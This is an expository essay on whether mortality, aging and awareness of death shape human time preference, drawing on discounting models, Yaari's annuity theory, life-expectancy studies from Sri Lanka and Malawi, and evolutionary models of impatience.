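# Finite lifespan, awareness of death and human time preference

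## What is time preference, and how could death affect it?

Time preference is how much less a person values a benefit because it comes later. Someone who chooses $100 today over $110 next year only because the $100 comes sooner is showing time preference. Economists use the idea to explain why people save and borrow, and psychologists use it in research on addiction, procrastination and impulsiveness.

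Economists have suspected that mortality affects time preference for as long as they have studied the subject. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), the Scottish economist John Rae made choice over time a topic of its own in 1834, and he listed the uncertainty of human life among the things that limit saving. "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals," he wrote. He added that people who spent lavishly in the West Indies lived economically once they moved to the healthier parts of Europe. The sailors are weak evidence, since reckless young men may be more likely to go to sea. The migrants are better evidence because the same people lived under both levels of danger, although much else also changed when they moved.

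Every human adult ages, will die and knows it, so we cannot tell from ordinary observation how much of human impatience, caution and choice of goals comes from those facts, or whether an agent that did not age or die would want different things. Both questions need more precise terms, because the word "impatient" covers several traits that people can have in any combination.

### Discount rates, horizons and goals

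The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a delayed benefit loses value to an agent. By convention, a rate of 5 percent means that $105 in a year is worth $100 now. The discount factor is the share of its value that a benefit keeps when it is delayed by one period. In this example, it is 100/105, or about 0.95. A time horizon is how far ahead an agent's plans and concerns reach. Goal content is what the agent wants, such as money or an afternoon with a friend.

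A person's discount rate is different from their horizon, which is how far ahead they think. In a hypothetical example, Ana has an annual discount rate of 5 percent but never thinks more than a year ahead, while Carl considers the next thirty years at a rate of 50 percent. Offered $100 now or $200 in three years, both take the $100, Ana because the later sum lies beyond her horizon and Carl because it is worth only about $59 to him. Offered $100 now or $120 in eleven months, Ana waits because the later sum is worth about $115 to her, but Carl takes the $100 because the later sum is worth only about $83 to him. Two people who both had Ana's rate and Carl's horizon could still spend the next decade on entirely different things, because their goals could differ.

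Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, model this separation with a chooser who discounts at a steady rate up to the point she has mentally simulated and ignores everything after it. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but it cites an older experiment that measured how far ahead people think without measuring their discount rates. Participants completed a story about a man named Bill, who wakes up and begins to think about his future. People addicted to heroin wrote about the next nine days on average, and matched controls wrote about the next 4.7 years.

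Researchers usually measure horizons with a survey question about which period matters most for a household's saving and spending. But when Zimmerman, Chin and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Question Design Matters*, randomly gave 5,175 Americans different sets of answers, those who saw a list of short periods reported shorter horizons. People also seem to have different horizons for different purposes. Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Everything in Its Own Time*, found that their respondents looked least far ahead for spending, further for saving, further still for investing, and furthest for retirement. *Financial Planning Horizon* (2014) reports that, with other household characteristics held equal, the horizon peaks at age 43, whereas it would be longest in youth if it simply tracked the years a person had left. The paper treats the horizon as a product of people's situation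 and not as a fixed time preference.

### The delay-discounting task

The standard way to estimate a discount rate is the delay-discounting task, in which people choose repeatedly between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. *Decision Making and Impulsivity in Young Adult Cannabis Users* used a version in which the later reward was always $800, with six different delays and six choices at each delay. After each choice, the computer adjusted the immediate sum to approach the indifference point, the amount that the participant valued as much as the delayed $800. The researchers then fitted a curve through the six indifference points.

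Two curves dominate the literature. Exponential discounting applies the same rate *r* over every period:

value = amount / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Hyperbolic discounting is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones:

value = amount / (1 + *kt*)

Here *t* is the delay, and a larger *k* means steeper discounting. A participant indifferent between $400 now and $800 in twelve months has a *k* of 1/12, or about 0.083 per month. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* gives the hyperbolic discount rate at delay *t* as *k*/(1 + *kt*), which shrinks as the delay grows. Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, describe a third curve, the quasi-hyperbolic, which multiplies every delayed reward by a fixed penalty β and then discounts exponentially. With β at 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, a reward loses 28 percent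 of its value in the first period and 10 percent of what remains in each period after that. The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic curves both describe present bias, a discount rate that is higher for the near future than for the far future.

The shape determines whether people stick to their plans. If *k* is 0.5, with *t* in months, $50 now is worth 50 and $80 in two months is worth 80/2, or 40, so a person choosing between them takes the $50. If both rewards are delayed by a year, the $50 in twelve months is worth 50/7, about 7.1, and the $80 in fourteen months is worth 80/8, or 10, so the same person prefers to wait for the $80. But if someone asks her again when the year is up, and her *k* hasn't changed, she will take the $50, a switch known as a preference reversal.

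An exponential chooser cannot do that. She compares $50 with $80 discounted over two months, and the two-month gap is the same whether it starts today or next year. If a reward keeps less than about 79 percent of its value to her for each month of delay, she takes the $50 both times. Otherwise she waits both times. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* notes one exception, which is that she can switch if the smaller reward has a higher exponential discount rate than the larger one. This assumption has some support, because people do discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

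Frederick and colleagues report preference reversals in humans and pigeons, but give reasons for caution about interpreting these as hyperbolic discounting. In the human studies, participants typically stated both preferences in one sitting, and researchers did not check later whether they actually switched. Daniel Read measured discounting over two years and over each of the three eight-month periods within them. He found roughly equal rates in all three periods, whereas hyperbolic discounting predicts falling rates. He also found more total discounting when the two years were divided than when they were treated as one interval. When Frederick and colleagues pooled the published estimates and excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, the decline in discount rates disappeared. People clearly discount short delays steeply, but it is much less certain that the rate keeps falling after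 the first year.

### What a measured rate contains

None of these curves explains why a person discounts. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) lists mortality, an inability to forecast the future, and pure time preference as separate possible mechanisms. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for every reason to care less about the future and "time preference" only for the plain wish to have good things sooner. The distinction matters for any argument about death. A man who saves nothing because he expects to die before he can spend the money discounts the future steeply, but he may have no time preference.

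Doubt about whether a later reward will arrive can explain much of the preference for an earlier one. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which 82 percent of one group preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When another group chose between a 50 percent chance of each, only 39 percent preferred the immediate option. Because the delay was the same for both groups, the difference seems to come from the first group valuing the one option that felt certain, rather than from a simple dislike of waiting. Frederick and colleagues think some published estimates might show no pure time preference after accounting for this uncertainty, inflation and the expectation of being richer later. Cohen and colleagues also point out that people do not consume a payment on the day they receive it, so a choice between two payments is only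 loosely a choice between an earlier and a later pleasure.

People's results on the task are still fairly stable over time. Keidel and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between results on two occasions up to a year apart. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no linear relation, and its square is the share of variation in one measure that goes along with the other. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes zero, there may be no relation. One study of 1,252 people in their review found a correlation of about 0.10 between discounting and some impulsive traits, with an interval that works out at roughly 0.04 to 0.15. The relation is probably real but very small, at about 1 percent of the variation.

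### Four facts about death

Four facts about death apply to human adults at once: their lives are finite, their mortality hazard (the probability of dying in the next year given survival so far) rises with age, they know that they will die, and they have feelings about it.

Demographers define aging as a death rate, or hazard, that rises with age. Human death rates double about every eight years of adult life, a pattern that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz discovered in 1825 (*Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*). Other species show that a creature can be mortal without aging. Naked mole-rats, a burrowing rodent, do die, but *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age* found no rise in their hazard with age, though the data could not exclude a rise that starts later than anyone has yet observed. Several species of the freshwater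 polyp *Hydra* have a low, constant death rate. *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* cites predictions that at least 5 percent of them would live past 1,000 years in a laboratory, which implies a yearly hazard of at most 0.3 percent. Their hazard could also rise at ages no one has yet observed. Turtles, for example, had a reputation for barely aging until a closer study found that their survival and reproduction do decline with age (*Horizons in the evolution of aging*).

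An agent that never ages but can still be killed therefore lacks only the increase in yearly risk of death that comes with age. Its life is still finite, because under any constant yearly risk of death it will eventually die, and it may know this and may mind. Arguments about such an agent do not automatically apply to one that cannot die at all, or vice versa.

Mortality, awareness of death and feelings about death are also distinct. A person can know that she will die and be calm about it. Pigeons age and die, presumably without knowing that they will, and they still show preference reversals, so awareness of death is probably not necessary for that pattern of choice.

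### Three routes from death to preferences

Death could have shaped human preferences through natural selection. Animals that put off eating or breeding often died before they could do either, so the survivors' descendants may have inherited impatience whether or not they ever think about dying. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson that selection favors discount rates linked to the mortality rate and the rate of population growth. On this account, making a living person immortal would not change her discount rate, because she was born with her impatience. Only a lineage that evolved without death, or an agent with no evolutionary ancestry, would lack this inherited impatience, and such an agent might still be impatient for some other reason.

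A person's own estimate of her chance of survival can make her discount the future even without inherited impatience or fear. If she thinks she has a 2 percent chance of dying within the year, a benefit due in a year is worth 2 percent less to her. If death were eliminated and she believed it, her discount rate should fall at once by about as much as her yearly risk of death.

For most people that would not be much. If the hazard is 0.1 percent at age 30 and doubles every eight years, it is still only 1.6 percent at 62. By contrast, Frederick and colleagues report that the median subject in a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler wanted $20 in a month, or $50 in a year, in place of $15 now. If fear of dying before collecting were the whole explanation, and the value of money rose in proportion to the amount, subjects who gave those answers would have had to expect a 25 percent chance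 of dying within the month and a 70 percent chance within the year.

Mortality risk also gives discounting the wrong shape. For someone who ages, each further year of delay carries a higher risk of death than the year before, so survival alone gives a discount rate that rises with delay, whereas in present bias the rate falls. The ageless agent with a constant, known hazard would discount exponentially, at the same rate for every delay. So a person's survival estimate might well affect how she saves for retirement, but it cannot be the main reason she prefers $15 today to $19 next month.

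The remaining way death could affect time preference is through awareness of it, meaning the thoughts and feelings that the prospect of death arouses beyond any calculation of the odds. Thinking about death might lead people to favor the present, or it might turn them toward things that will outlast them. It might also change their goals without changing their discount rate. According to socioemotional selectivity theory, people who see their time as limited favor emotionally meaningful goals over exploration and learning. Terror management theory holds that people cling to cultural worldviews and self-esteem partly to contain anxiety about death. If the effect comes from awareness, removing death would change preferences only in people who knew it was gone, and removing the dread of death could change them just as much even if people still died.

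Experimenters can test part of this by asking people to think about dying just before a delay-discounting task. An earlier experiment found that such thoughts made people more patient. Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, repeated that experiment with new participants. They preregistered the study, meaning they put their plan on public record beforehand, which left little room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Among 189 participants, those who wrote about their own death were slightly less patient than those who wrote about dental pain, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size originally reported, but the study could have missed a much weaker effect in either direction.

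## Do people plan further ahead when they expect to live longer?

People who expect to live longer invest more in things whose benefits come later. In Sri Lanka and Malawi, where life expectancy rose quickly enough for researchers to track the effects, each extra year of life expectancy was associated with about a tenth of a year more schooling. People in Malawi also saved more. This does not necessarily mean that they became more patient. A longer life gives people more years to benefit from an education, so they would want more of it even if their discount rates had not changed.

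### Yaari's model

The usual way to keep survival and impatience apart comes from the economist Menahem Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Aase (2012) counts him among the first to bring an uncertain lifetime into the theory of the consumer. The person in Yaari's model decides how much to consume at each future date, and she cares about consumption at a given date only if she is alive to enjoy it. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, writes the quantity she tries to maximize as the expected value of

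∫ e^(−ρ*t*) × *u*(*c*(*t*)) × 1{alive at *t*} d*t*

Here *c*(*t*) is her consumption *t* years from now, *u* is the satisfaction she gets from it, and ρ is her pure time preference. The last factor equals 1 while she lives and 0 afterwards. Its average is simply the probability that she is still alive, *S*(*t*), so the weight she puts on satisfaction in year *t* is

e^(−ρ*t*) × *S*(*t*)

If her mortality hazard is λ, *S*(*t*) shrinks at the rate λ and the whole weight shrinks at the rate ρ + λ, so the hazard adds to the discount rate. A woman with a pure time preference of 1 percent a year and a 7 percent hazard in effect discounts the coming year at about 8 percent.

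Yaari also showed when old people should not spend fast, even though this reasoning seems to imply that they should. Milevsky writes in *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari* that Yaari was a doctoral student when he became the first economist to include annuities in the standard model of lifetime saving. An annuity is a contract that pays its owner until she dies. Suppose that 100 people, each with a 7 percent chance of dying within the year, pay $100 each into a pool that earns no interest. At the end of the year, about 93 survivors divide the $10,000, and each gets about $107.50. An annuity is fair when, as in this example, the survivors receive all the money and the insurer keeps no profit.

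The extra $7.50 exactly makes up for the risk of not being there to collect. To see why, take a saver who moves money from this year to next until the last dollar is worth as much to her either way. Without annuities, that point satisfies

*u*′(*c*₀) = β × *p* × *R* × *u*′(*c*₁)

where *u*′ is the satisfaction from one more dollar, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are consumption this year and next, β is her discount factor apart from any risk of death, *p* is her chance of surviving the year, and *R* is what a saved dollar grows to with interest. With a fair annuity, a saved dollar becomes *R*/*p* if she survives. The equation turns into

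*u*′(*c*₀) = β × *p* × (*R*/*p*) × *u*′(*c*₁) = β × *R* × *u*′(*c*₁)

and *p* has dropped out. She plans the same growth in her consumption from year to year as an immortal with the same β would plan.

In continuous time, and with a common form of *u*, consumption grows at (*r* − ρ − λ)/γ a year without annuities and at (*r* − ρ)/γ with fair ones, where *r* is the interest rate and γ measures how much the person dislikes uneven consumption. If *r* is 3 percent, ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and the hazard λ is 7 percent, she plans to cut her spending by 2.5 percent a year without annuities and to raise it by 1 percent a year with them. An economist who saw only her spending, and didn't know whether she could buy annuities, might easily conclude that she was impatient in one case and patient in the other, although her preferences are the same in both.

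*On Uncertain Lifetimes* presents a year-by-year model in which a person has no time preference, the interest rate is zero and annuities are fair. The discount factor β and the gross interest rate *R* are then both 1, so she chooses the same consumption for every year, including those she will probably not reach.

When people can buy fair annuities, the risk of dying doesn't affect how fast their consumption grows, but life expectancy still affects how much they can consume. At zero interest, $600,000 buys a fair annuity of $30,000 a year for someone with a remaining life expectancy of 20 years, but only $20,000 a year for someone with 30. The second person has to spend less each year or have saved more beforehand. In that sense, a longer expected life makes her plan further ahead even when survival risk doesn't affect how she trades consumption in one year for consumption in the next.

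However, few people buy annuities voluntarily. For everyone else, the mortality hazard remains part of the discount rate, and how much it matters depends on its size relative to the rest of that rate.

### How much discounting could death explain?

Milevsky illustrates the model with a smooth mortality curve of the Gompertz type:

λ = (1/*b*) × exp((age − *m*)/*b*)

In his example *m*, the age at which deaths are most common, is 89.3, and *b*, which sets how fast the risk of death rises with age, is 9.5. These values put the chance of dying within a year at about 0.02 percent at age 30, 0.5 percent at 60 and 7 percent at 85. He drew the curve for a 65-year-old, and it is too low for young people because it leaves out accidents and other deaths that have little to do with aging. A harsher assumption is that the risk is 0.1 percent at 30 and doubles every eight years, which makes it 1.3 percent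 at 60 and 12 percent at 85. Neither curve is an official life table, but they are close enough to each other for a rough calculation.

If someone discounts next year's benefits at a total rate *D* and has a chance *h* of dying first, then taking away the risk of death would leave a rate of (1 + *D*)(1 − *h*) − 1. For an 85-year-old with a total rate of 20 percent and a 7 percent chance of dying, that is 1.2 × 0.93 − 1, or 11.6 percent. Death would account for the other 8.4 points, which is 42 percent of her rate. The same sum for other ages and rates gives these shares:

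| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Share of a 5% discount rate | Share of a 20% discount rate | Share of a 50% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.02 to 0.1% | 0.4 to 2% | 0.1 to 0.6% | 0.1 to 0.3% |
| 60 | 0.5 to 1.3% | 11 to 27% | 3 to 8% | 2 to 4% |
| 85 | 7 to 12% | more than all of it | 42 to 72% | 21 to 36% |

Mortality therefore explains almost none of a 30-year-old's impatience. At 60, it might explain a noticeable part of a low discount rate. At 85, it could explain most of a 20 percent rate, and someone that age who discounted at only 5 percent would have to be unusually healthy or thinking of someone besides herself. Discount rates measured in laboratory studies are often far higher than these. The median subject in Thaler's 1981 study discounted at more than 230 percent a year, and mortality at age 60 could account for at most about 2 percent of that rate.

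These shares are upper limits because they assume that a delayed payment is worthless if the person dies first, though in practice it might go to her family.

The risk of dying before a benefit arrives matters more when the delay is long. On Milevsky's curve, a 65-year-old has about an 87 percent chance of reaching 75, which lowers the value of a benefit at 75 as much as a steady discount rate of 1.5 percent a year. She has only a 5 percent chance of reaching 100, equivalent to a steady rate of about 9 percent a year. Changes in expected lifespan are therefore most likely to affect decisions about schooling and saving for old age.

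### When life expectancy changed

Schooling is a good place to look for evidence that people plan further ahead when they expect to live longer, but more schooling would not prove that they had become more patient. Suppose a year of school costs $100 in lost wages and raises later earnings by $10 a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the raise is worth about $77 today if it lasts ten years and about $125 if it lasts twenty. A student who expected to work for ten years would leave school and one who expected to work for twenty would stay, even if they had the same time preference.

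Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited neurological disorder that shortens life. They compared people who started with the same risk but differed in whether they had inherited the mutation that causes the disease. Chance decides which children of an affected parent inherit it, so the two groups should have had similar families and opportunities. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. A life expectancy 10 percent shorter went with college attendance about 10 percent lower (an elasticity of about 1.0).

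The comparison controls well for differences in upbringing, but less well for the disease's effects other than a shorter life. Huntington disease also damages movement and thinking, and it can end a career years before death. A carrier who gives up on college could be responding to early symptoms, to the prospect of fewer healthy working years, or to distress at the diagnosis. Any of these could reduce her schooling without changing how she values the future.

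Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, studied deaths in childbirth because they wanted a risk of death that did not also make schoolchildren ill. Between 1946 and 1953, Sri Lanka built health centers, trained birth attendants, provided free ambulances and introduced drugs such as penicillin. Maternal deaths fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births. Women had about five children each, so at these rates a girl's lifetime risk of dying in childbirth fell from around 9 percent to about 2.5 percent. This added 1.5 years to a 15-year-old girl's life expectancy, counting only the years before age 65.

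This risk was especially useful to study because women face it after they have left school, so it affects the return on education without affecting who survives to be educated. It also comes early in adulthood, so each death avoided adds many years of life. And it directly affects only women, so boys can serve as a comparison group. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney measured how much girls' education rose relative to boys' and tested whether girls' relative gain was larger in districts where maternal deaths had fallen further. The effect of a new school that helped both sexes equally would cancel out.

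Girls did gain more in those districts. The fall in maternal deaths raised female literacy by about one percentage point and schooling by 0.17 years, or 4 percent. That is 0.11 years of schooling for each extra year of life expectancy. The implied elasticity is between 0.6 and 1.0, close to the Huntington estimate despite the different danger, country and level of education.

Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney explain their result without any change in preferences. In their model, a household adds up a daughter's future earnings at a fixed discount rate and multiplies the earnings she would have after childbearing age by her chance of surviving childbirth. When that chance rises, so does the best amount of schooling. The data are consistent with this account but do not rule out that parents also came to value the future differently. Because the data contain no record of what parents believed,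 the explanation also depends on the assumption that families noticed the improvement, which is plausible for a risk so large and visible. Falling maternal deaths could also have affected schooling by changing how many children women planned to have, though Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney note that theory does not determine the direction of that effect.

### HIV treatment in Malawi

Researchers asked people in Malawi what they believed about how long they would live. The country's AIDS epidemic was among the worst in the world, with about 15 percent of adults infected at its peak in the late 1990s. In June 2004 the government began offering free antiretroviral drugs, which slow the progression of AIDS, at nine clinics. By the end of 2010 nearly 300 clinics provided them. United Nations estimates imply that eliminating AIDS deaths would add 12.7 years to life expectancy.

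In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler used a survey that followed the same rural Malawians over several years. They compared how people's behavior changed once AIDS drugs arrived, depending on each household's distance by road to the nearest clinic that offered them. The program used existing clinics, and living near a clinic without the drugs made no difference to saving or schooling, so the results probably don't reflect nearness to medical care in general.

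In 2006, before treatment was available nearby, only 20 percent of respondents had any savings. By 2010, living half as far from treatment (about 6 kilometers closer for the average respondent) raised the chance of having savings by 10 percentage points and the total saved by about half. Parents who lived that much closer spent $2.50 more per child on education over three months, compared with an average of a little over $3, and their children completed 0.3 more years of school. Neither spending on children's clothes nor reported earnings rose, so people do not seem to have simply become richer.

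Those 6 kilometers also added 6.0 years to respondents' own estimates of how long they would live, the link that the Sri Lankan data lack. The effect on savings was larger among respondents who had tested negative for HIV, which sick people getting treatment and going back to work would not explain. The drugs lengthened the expected lives of HIV-negative respondents by making them less likely to catch HIV and less likely to die of it if they did. The evidence on their education spending is less convincing, because the estimated effect was about 30 percent smaller than for the whole sample and no longer statistically significant.

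The increase in saving is more informative than the increase in schooling, because theory does not predict whether saving should rise or fall. People who expect to reach old age have a reason to save for it. But people who expect more healthy working years have less need to save, and those who had been saving for an AIDS illness could now spend the money. Baranov and Kohler also suggest that families who could not borrow may have saved to pay for schooling, which had just become more worthwhile. So the rise in saving doesn't show a lower discount rate either. The evidence for it is also weaker than for the schooling result, because the survey did not record savings before 2006 and Baranov and Kohler had to estimate the earlier trend from other information.

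Spending on farm inputs gives mild evidence that treatment changed the payoffs from investing rather than people's preferences. If treatment had made people more patient in general, they should have spent more on all investments, including seed and fertilizer that pay off at the next harvest. A longer life expectancy should make little difference to those purchases, since nearly everyone expects to live until the harvest. Baranov and Kohler found no increase in spending on farm inputs, and their estimates were often slightly negative. However, the estimates were imprecise, and families with little cash may have had to cut spending on fertilizer to cover school fees.

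Baranov, Kohler and a colleague found in separate work that people living near treatment worried less about dying of AIDS, had better mental health and spent more time working on their farms. Some of the extra investment could therefore have come from relief from dread, which improved people's mental health and helped them work more, and not only from a higher expected return. Baranov and Kohler accept that they cannot rule this out. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure discount rates directly before and after the drugs arrived, using delays short enough for survival to be irrelevant.

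In Malawi, Baranov and Kohler used the difference between boys' and girls' gains in life expectancy to separate the effect of the child's own lifespan from that of the parents'. They found that each extra year of life expectancy raised schooling by about 0.1 years, almost exactly the Sri Lankan figure. These are only two estimates, but they come from different continents, half a century apart, and involve different causes of death.

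### What people believe about their own survival

Yaari's saver acts on her own estimate of her chances of survival, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2024), in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, surveyed rural Malawians aged 45 and over. On average, respondents gave themselves a 67 percent chance of surviving the next five years, while life tables for people like them implied 83 to 87 percent. The respondents' estimate means a risk of dying of nearly 8 percent a year, compared with 3 to 4 percent in the life tables. In Yaari's model, this pessimism alone would add 4 or 5 percentage points to the yearly discount rate of someone who acted on it.

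The same people's beliefs about HIV help to explain their pessimism. Several years earlier, they had estimated a 63 percent chance of catching the virus from having unprotected sex once with an infected person, when the true average is below 0.5 percent. They had also lived through two decades of frequent funerals. Ciancio and colleagues suggest that people may remember deaths vividly without weighing them against the much larger number of people who did not die.

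If pessimism holds back investment, accurate information might increase it. Ciancio and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, assigning 58 villages to receive information about mortality and 57 as controls. People in the first group watched three short videos in which local actors explained that Malawians now live longer because of better food, health care and HIV treatment. Interviewers then showed them pictures of how many out of ten people of their age and sex would still be alive in five and in ten years. The researchers interviewed the final sample of 1,481 people again about a year later.

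The information changed behavior. In the informed villages, the predicted share of people who had several partners and did not use a condom was 6.4 percent, compared with 7.6 percent in the other villages. The predicted share who had no sex in the past year was 36.1 percent, compared with 33.3 percent. These numbers are consistent with people taking fewer risks because they had learned they could expect to live longer, but they don't by themselves establish that reason.

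But the participants barely changed their beliefs about their own survival. A year later, the informed group had raised their estimate of a healthy stranger's chance of surviving five years by about 4 percentage points relative to the control group, but their estimate of their own chance by only 0.4 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly −2 to +3). They became more careful because they had learned that people with HIV now live longer and inferred that more of their potential partners were infected. Their caution was a sensible response to a higher risk of infection and had nothing to do with expecting to live longer themselves.

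The trial also gives reason to be cautious about the other studies, because without its questions about belief, it would have looked like good evidence that people invest more in their health when they expect to live longer. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2020 working paper) also reports that the informed group invested more in agriculture. This apparent sign of longer planning is hard to attribute to expected lifespan, because people's estimates of their own lifespans had not risen.

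Ciancio and colleagues think people keep their beliefs about their own survival partly because they know things about their health and habits that statistics leave out, and partly because of traditional beliefs. Respondents whose survival estimates were furthest from the life tables revised them no more than others did. Personal information has not always changed beliefs more effectively. Baranov and Kohler cite a study in which Thornton gave people their own HIV test results, which changed their beliefs about their status only briefly. Because the change did not last, the study could not detect any effect on saving. The arrival of treatment did raise people's expectations of their own survival, perhaps because they could see their neighbors recover. The treatment study is therefore the better test of whether expecting a longer life changes plans, although only the information trial was randomized.

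### Plans that continue after death

The simplest version of Yaari's model assumes that people place no value on anything that happens after they die, but few people seem to think that way. Suppose a woman has a 7 percent chance of dying within the year and values a dollar left to her children half as much as a dollar for herself. Then $100 due next year is worth $93 for the chance that she lives, plus $3.50 for the chance that she dies. The risk of death lowers the money's value by 3.5 percent, rather than the 7 percent in the simplest model. If she valued her children's dollar as much as her own, the risk of death would give her no reason to discount the money.

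People often buy life insurance, which costs money now and pays out only after the buyer dies. They also tend to avoid annuities, even though in Yaari's model fair annuities would let them consume more in every year they live. Economists have commonly said that people avoid annuities because they want to leave an inheritance, and an annuity stops paying when its owner dies. But neither habit proves that people want to leave money to others. Aase points out that there are other possible reasons to buy life insurance, and someone might refuse an annuity because she distrusts the insurer or wants to keep cash available for medical bills.

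The schooling studies may be better evidence, although they were designed for another purpose. Parents decide how long a young child stays in school, and much of the return comes after the parents have died. In Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney's model, the household counts a daughter's earnings up to the end of her own life and discounts them at the same rate throughout, with no drop when her parents die. Sri Lankan parents behaved roughly as the model predicts. When girls' life expectancy rose, girls gained schooling relative to boys. Boys' parents had just as much reason as girls' parents to expect longer lives for themselves, so the parents were responding to their daughters' lifespans rather than their own. Part of their motive could have been support in old age, so the result does not measure how much they cared about what happened after they died.

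Respondents in Malawi who had HIV, or whose status was unknown, seem to have responded to treatment differently from those who had tested negative. Baranov and Kohler infer from this difference that people with HIV drew down their savings while spending more on their children's education. The inference is indirect and concerns a mixed group, but if it is right, these parents were moving money from savings they could use themselves to education that would mainly benefit their children. That is hard to explain with a model in which savers value only their own consumption.

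The effect of life expectancy on people's plans also depends on the type of investment. Baranov and Kohler observe that an education is lost when the person who has it dies, whereas land, livestock or tools can pass to somebody else. A short life expectancy should therefore discourage people from training for a long career much more than from improving a farm that their children will inherit.

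## Did evolution make people impatient because they die?

Economists and anthropologists have used mathematical models to work out whether people could have inherited impatience from ancestors who often died young. Early death can favor impatience in these models, depending largely on what stops the population from growing.

### From Fisher to Rogers

The American economist Irving Fisher observed in 1930 that people have a reason to discount a future reward if they may die before receiving it. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, begin their account of the evolutionary theories with this remark. However, Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, point out that people can take the risk of death into account without inheriting any impatience. If they had also inherited a discount for that risk, they would count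 it twice. Robson and Samuelson assume that our ancestors did not make such calculations. On their account, selection gave people wants for things like food, shelter and status, and shaped how strongly people want them now rather than later to suit ancestral conditions.

Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart published one of the first evolutionary models in 1990. According to *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* (Chu, Chien and Lee, 2008), each person in the model lives for a single period and invests in her offspring, and the most successful lineages discount at the rate of population growth. If a population grows by 2 percent a year, a child born next year will make up a 2 percent smaller share of it than a child born now, so a delayed birth counts for less. Nobody in the model risks dying early, so all the discounting comes from growth.

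Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, added a life cycle and sexual reproduction. He assumed that human preferences had reached an evolutionary equilibrium, where no mutation that changed them could spread. People should then be indifferent between two options that contribute equally to later generations. Rogers applied this to a mother who gives something up so that her daughter can benefit when she reaches the mother's present age. At that age, each woman can expect the same number of further births. But the daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so her benefit has to be twice the mother's sacrifice for the mother to be indifferent.

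The mother's investment therefore has to double within a generation. Rogers used a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and assumed no population growth. The required return is then ln 2 / 28.9, or 2.4 percent a year. He concluded that selection should have produced a long-run real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of about 2 percent, which he considered close to what economists observe.

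This formula contains no death rate. Rogers also calculated discount rates at each age from historical birth records and standard mortality tables, and they were nearly the same for women with a life expectancy of 20 years as for women with a life expectancy of 80. He held the size of the population constant, so a population with more deaths also had to have more births. The higher birth rate raised the value of a delayed benefit almost as much as the higher death rate lowered it.

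In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment*, Robson and Szentes (2008) support Rogers's general approach but show that his interest rate does not follow from it. A mother of 20 could save for her newborn daughter for 20 years, and a mother of 30 could save for hers for 30 years. Money doubles in 20 years at about 3.5 percent and in 30 years at about 2.3 percent. If the market paid 3 percent, the younger mother would gain nothing by saving this way, while the older one would want to save more than Rogers's calculation allows. No single interest rate lets both mothers break even, so we cannot work out the rate by assuming they do.

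Robson and Szentes illustrate the problem with an imaginary species that lives for at most three periods. Parents save for their offspring, but save nothing for a daughter to use when she reaches her mother's current age. The trade-off between present and future depends on how much extra resources improve survival at each age, and the example yields no general interest rate. They also object that Rogers measured the value of offspring with a formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher that treats all newborns as alike, although a child who inherits savings is more likely to survive than a sibling who inherits nothing. In their example, a parent who followed Rogers's formula would save too little.

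Sexual reproduction might even make people more patient. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) used a later model to compare parents who reproduce sexually with parents who produce exact copies of themselves. The sexual parents spent more on their own survival and less on their offspring, who shared only half their genes. This made them more likely to be alive in the next period, which gave them a reason to be patient.

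### Growth plus death

Robson and Samuelson's result is simpler than Rogers's and does include death. They conclude that selection favors a discount rate equal to the population growth rate plus the death rate.

Suppose that people can give birth only at ages one and two, and that they have a chance *S* of surviving each period. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the births that a person can expect at each age if she lives to reach it. For every person born one period ago, *S* are alive now at age one. For every person born two periods ago, *S*² are alive now at age two. If *B* stands for births, then

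*B*(now) = *x*₁ × *S* × *B*(one period ago) + *x*₂ × *S*² × *B*(two periods ago)

A population like this settles into steady growth by some factor φ each period. Births one period ago were therefore *B*/φ and births two periods ago were *B*/φ². Dividing the equation by *B* gives

1 = *x*₁ × (*S*/φ) + *x*₂ × (*S*/φ)²

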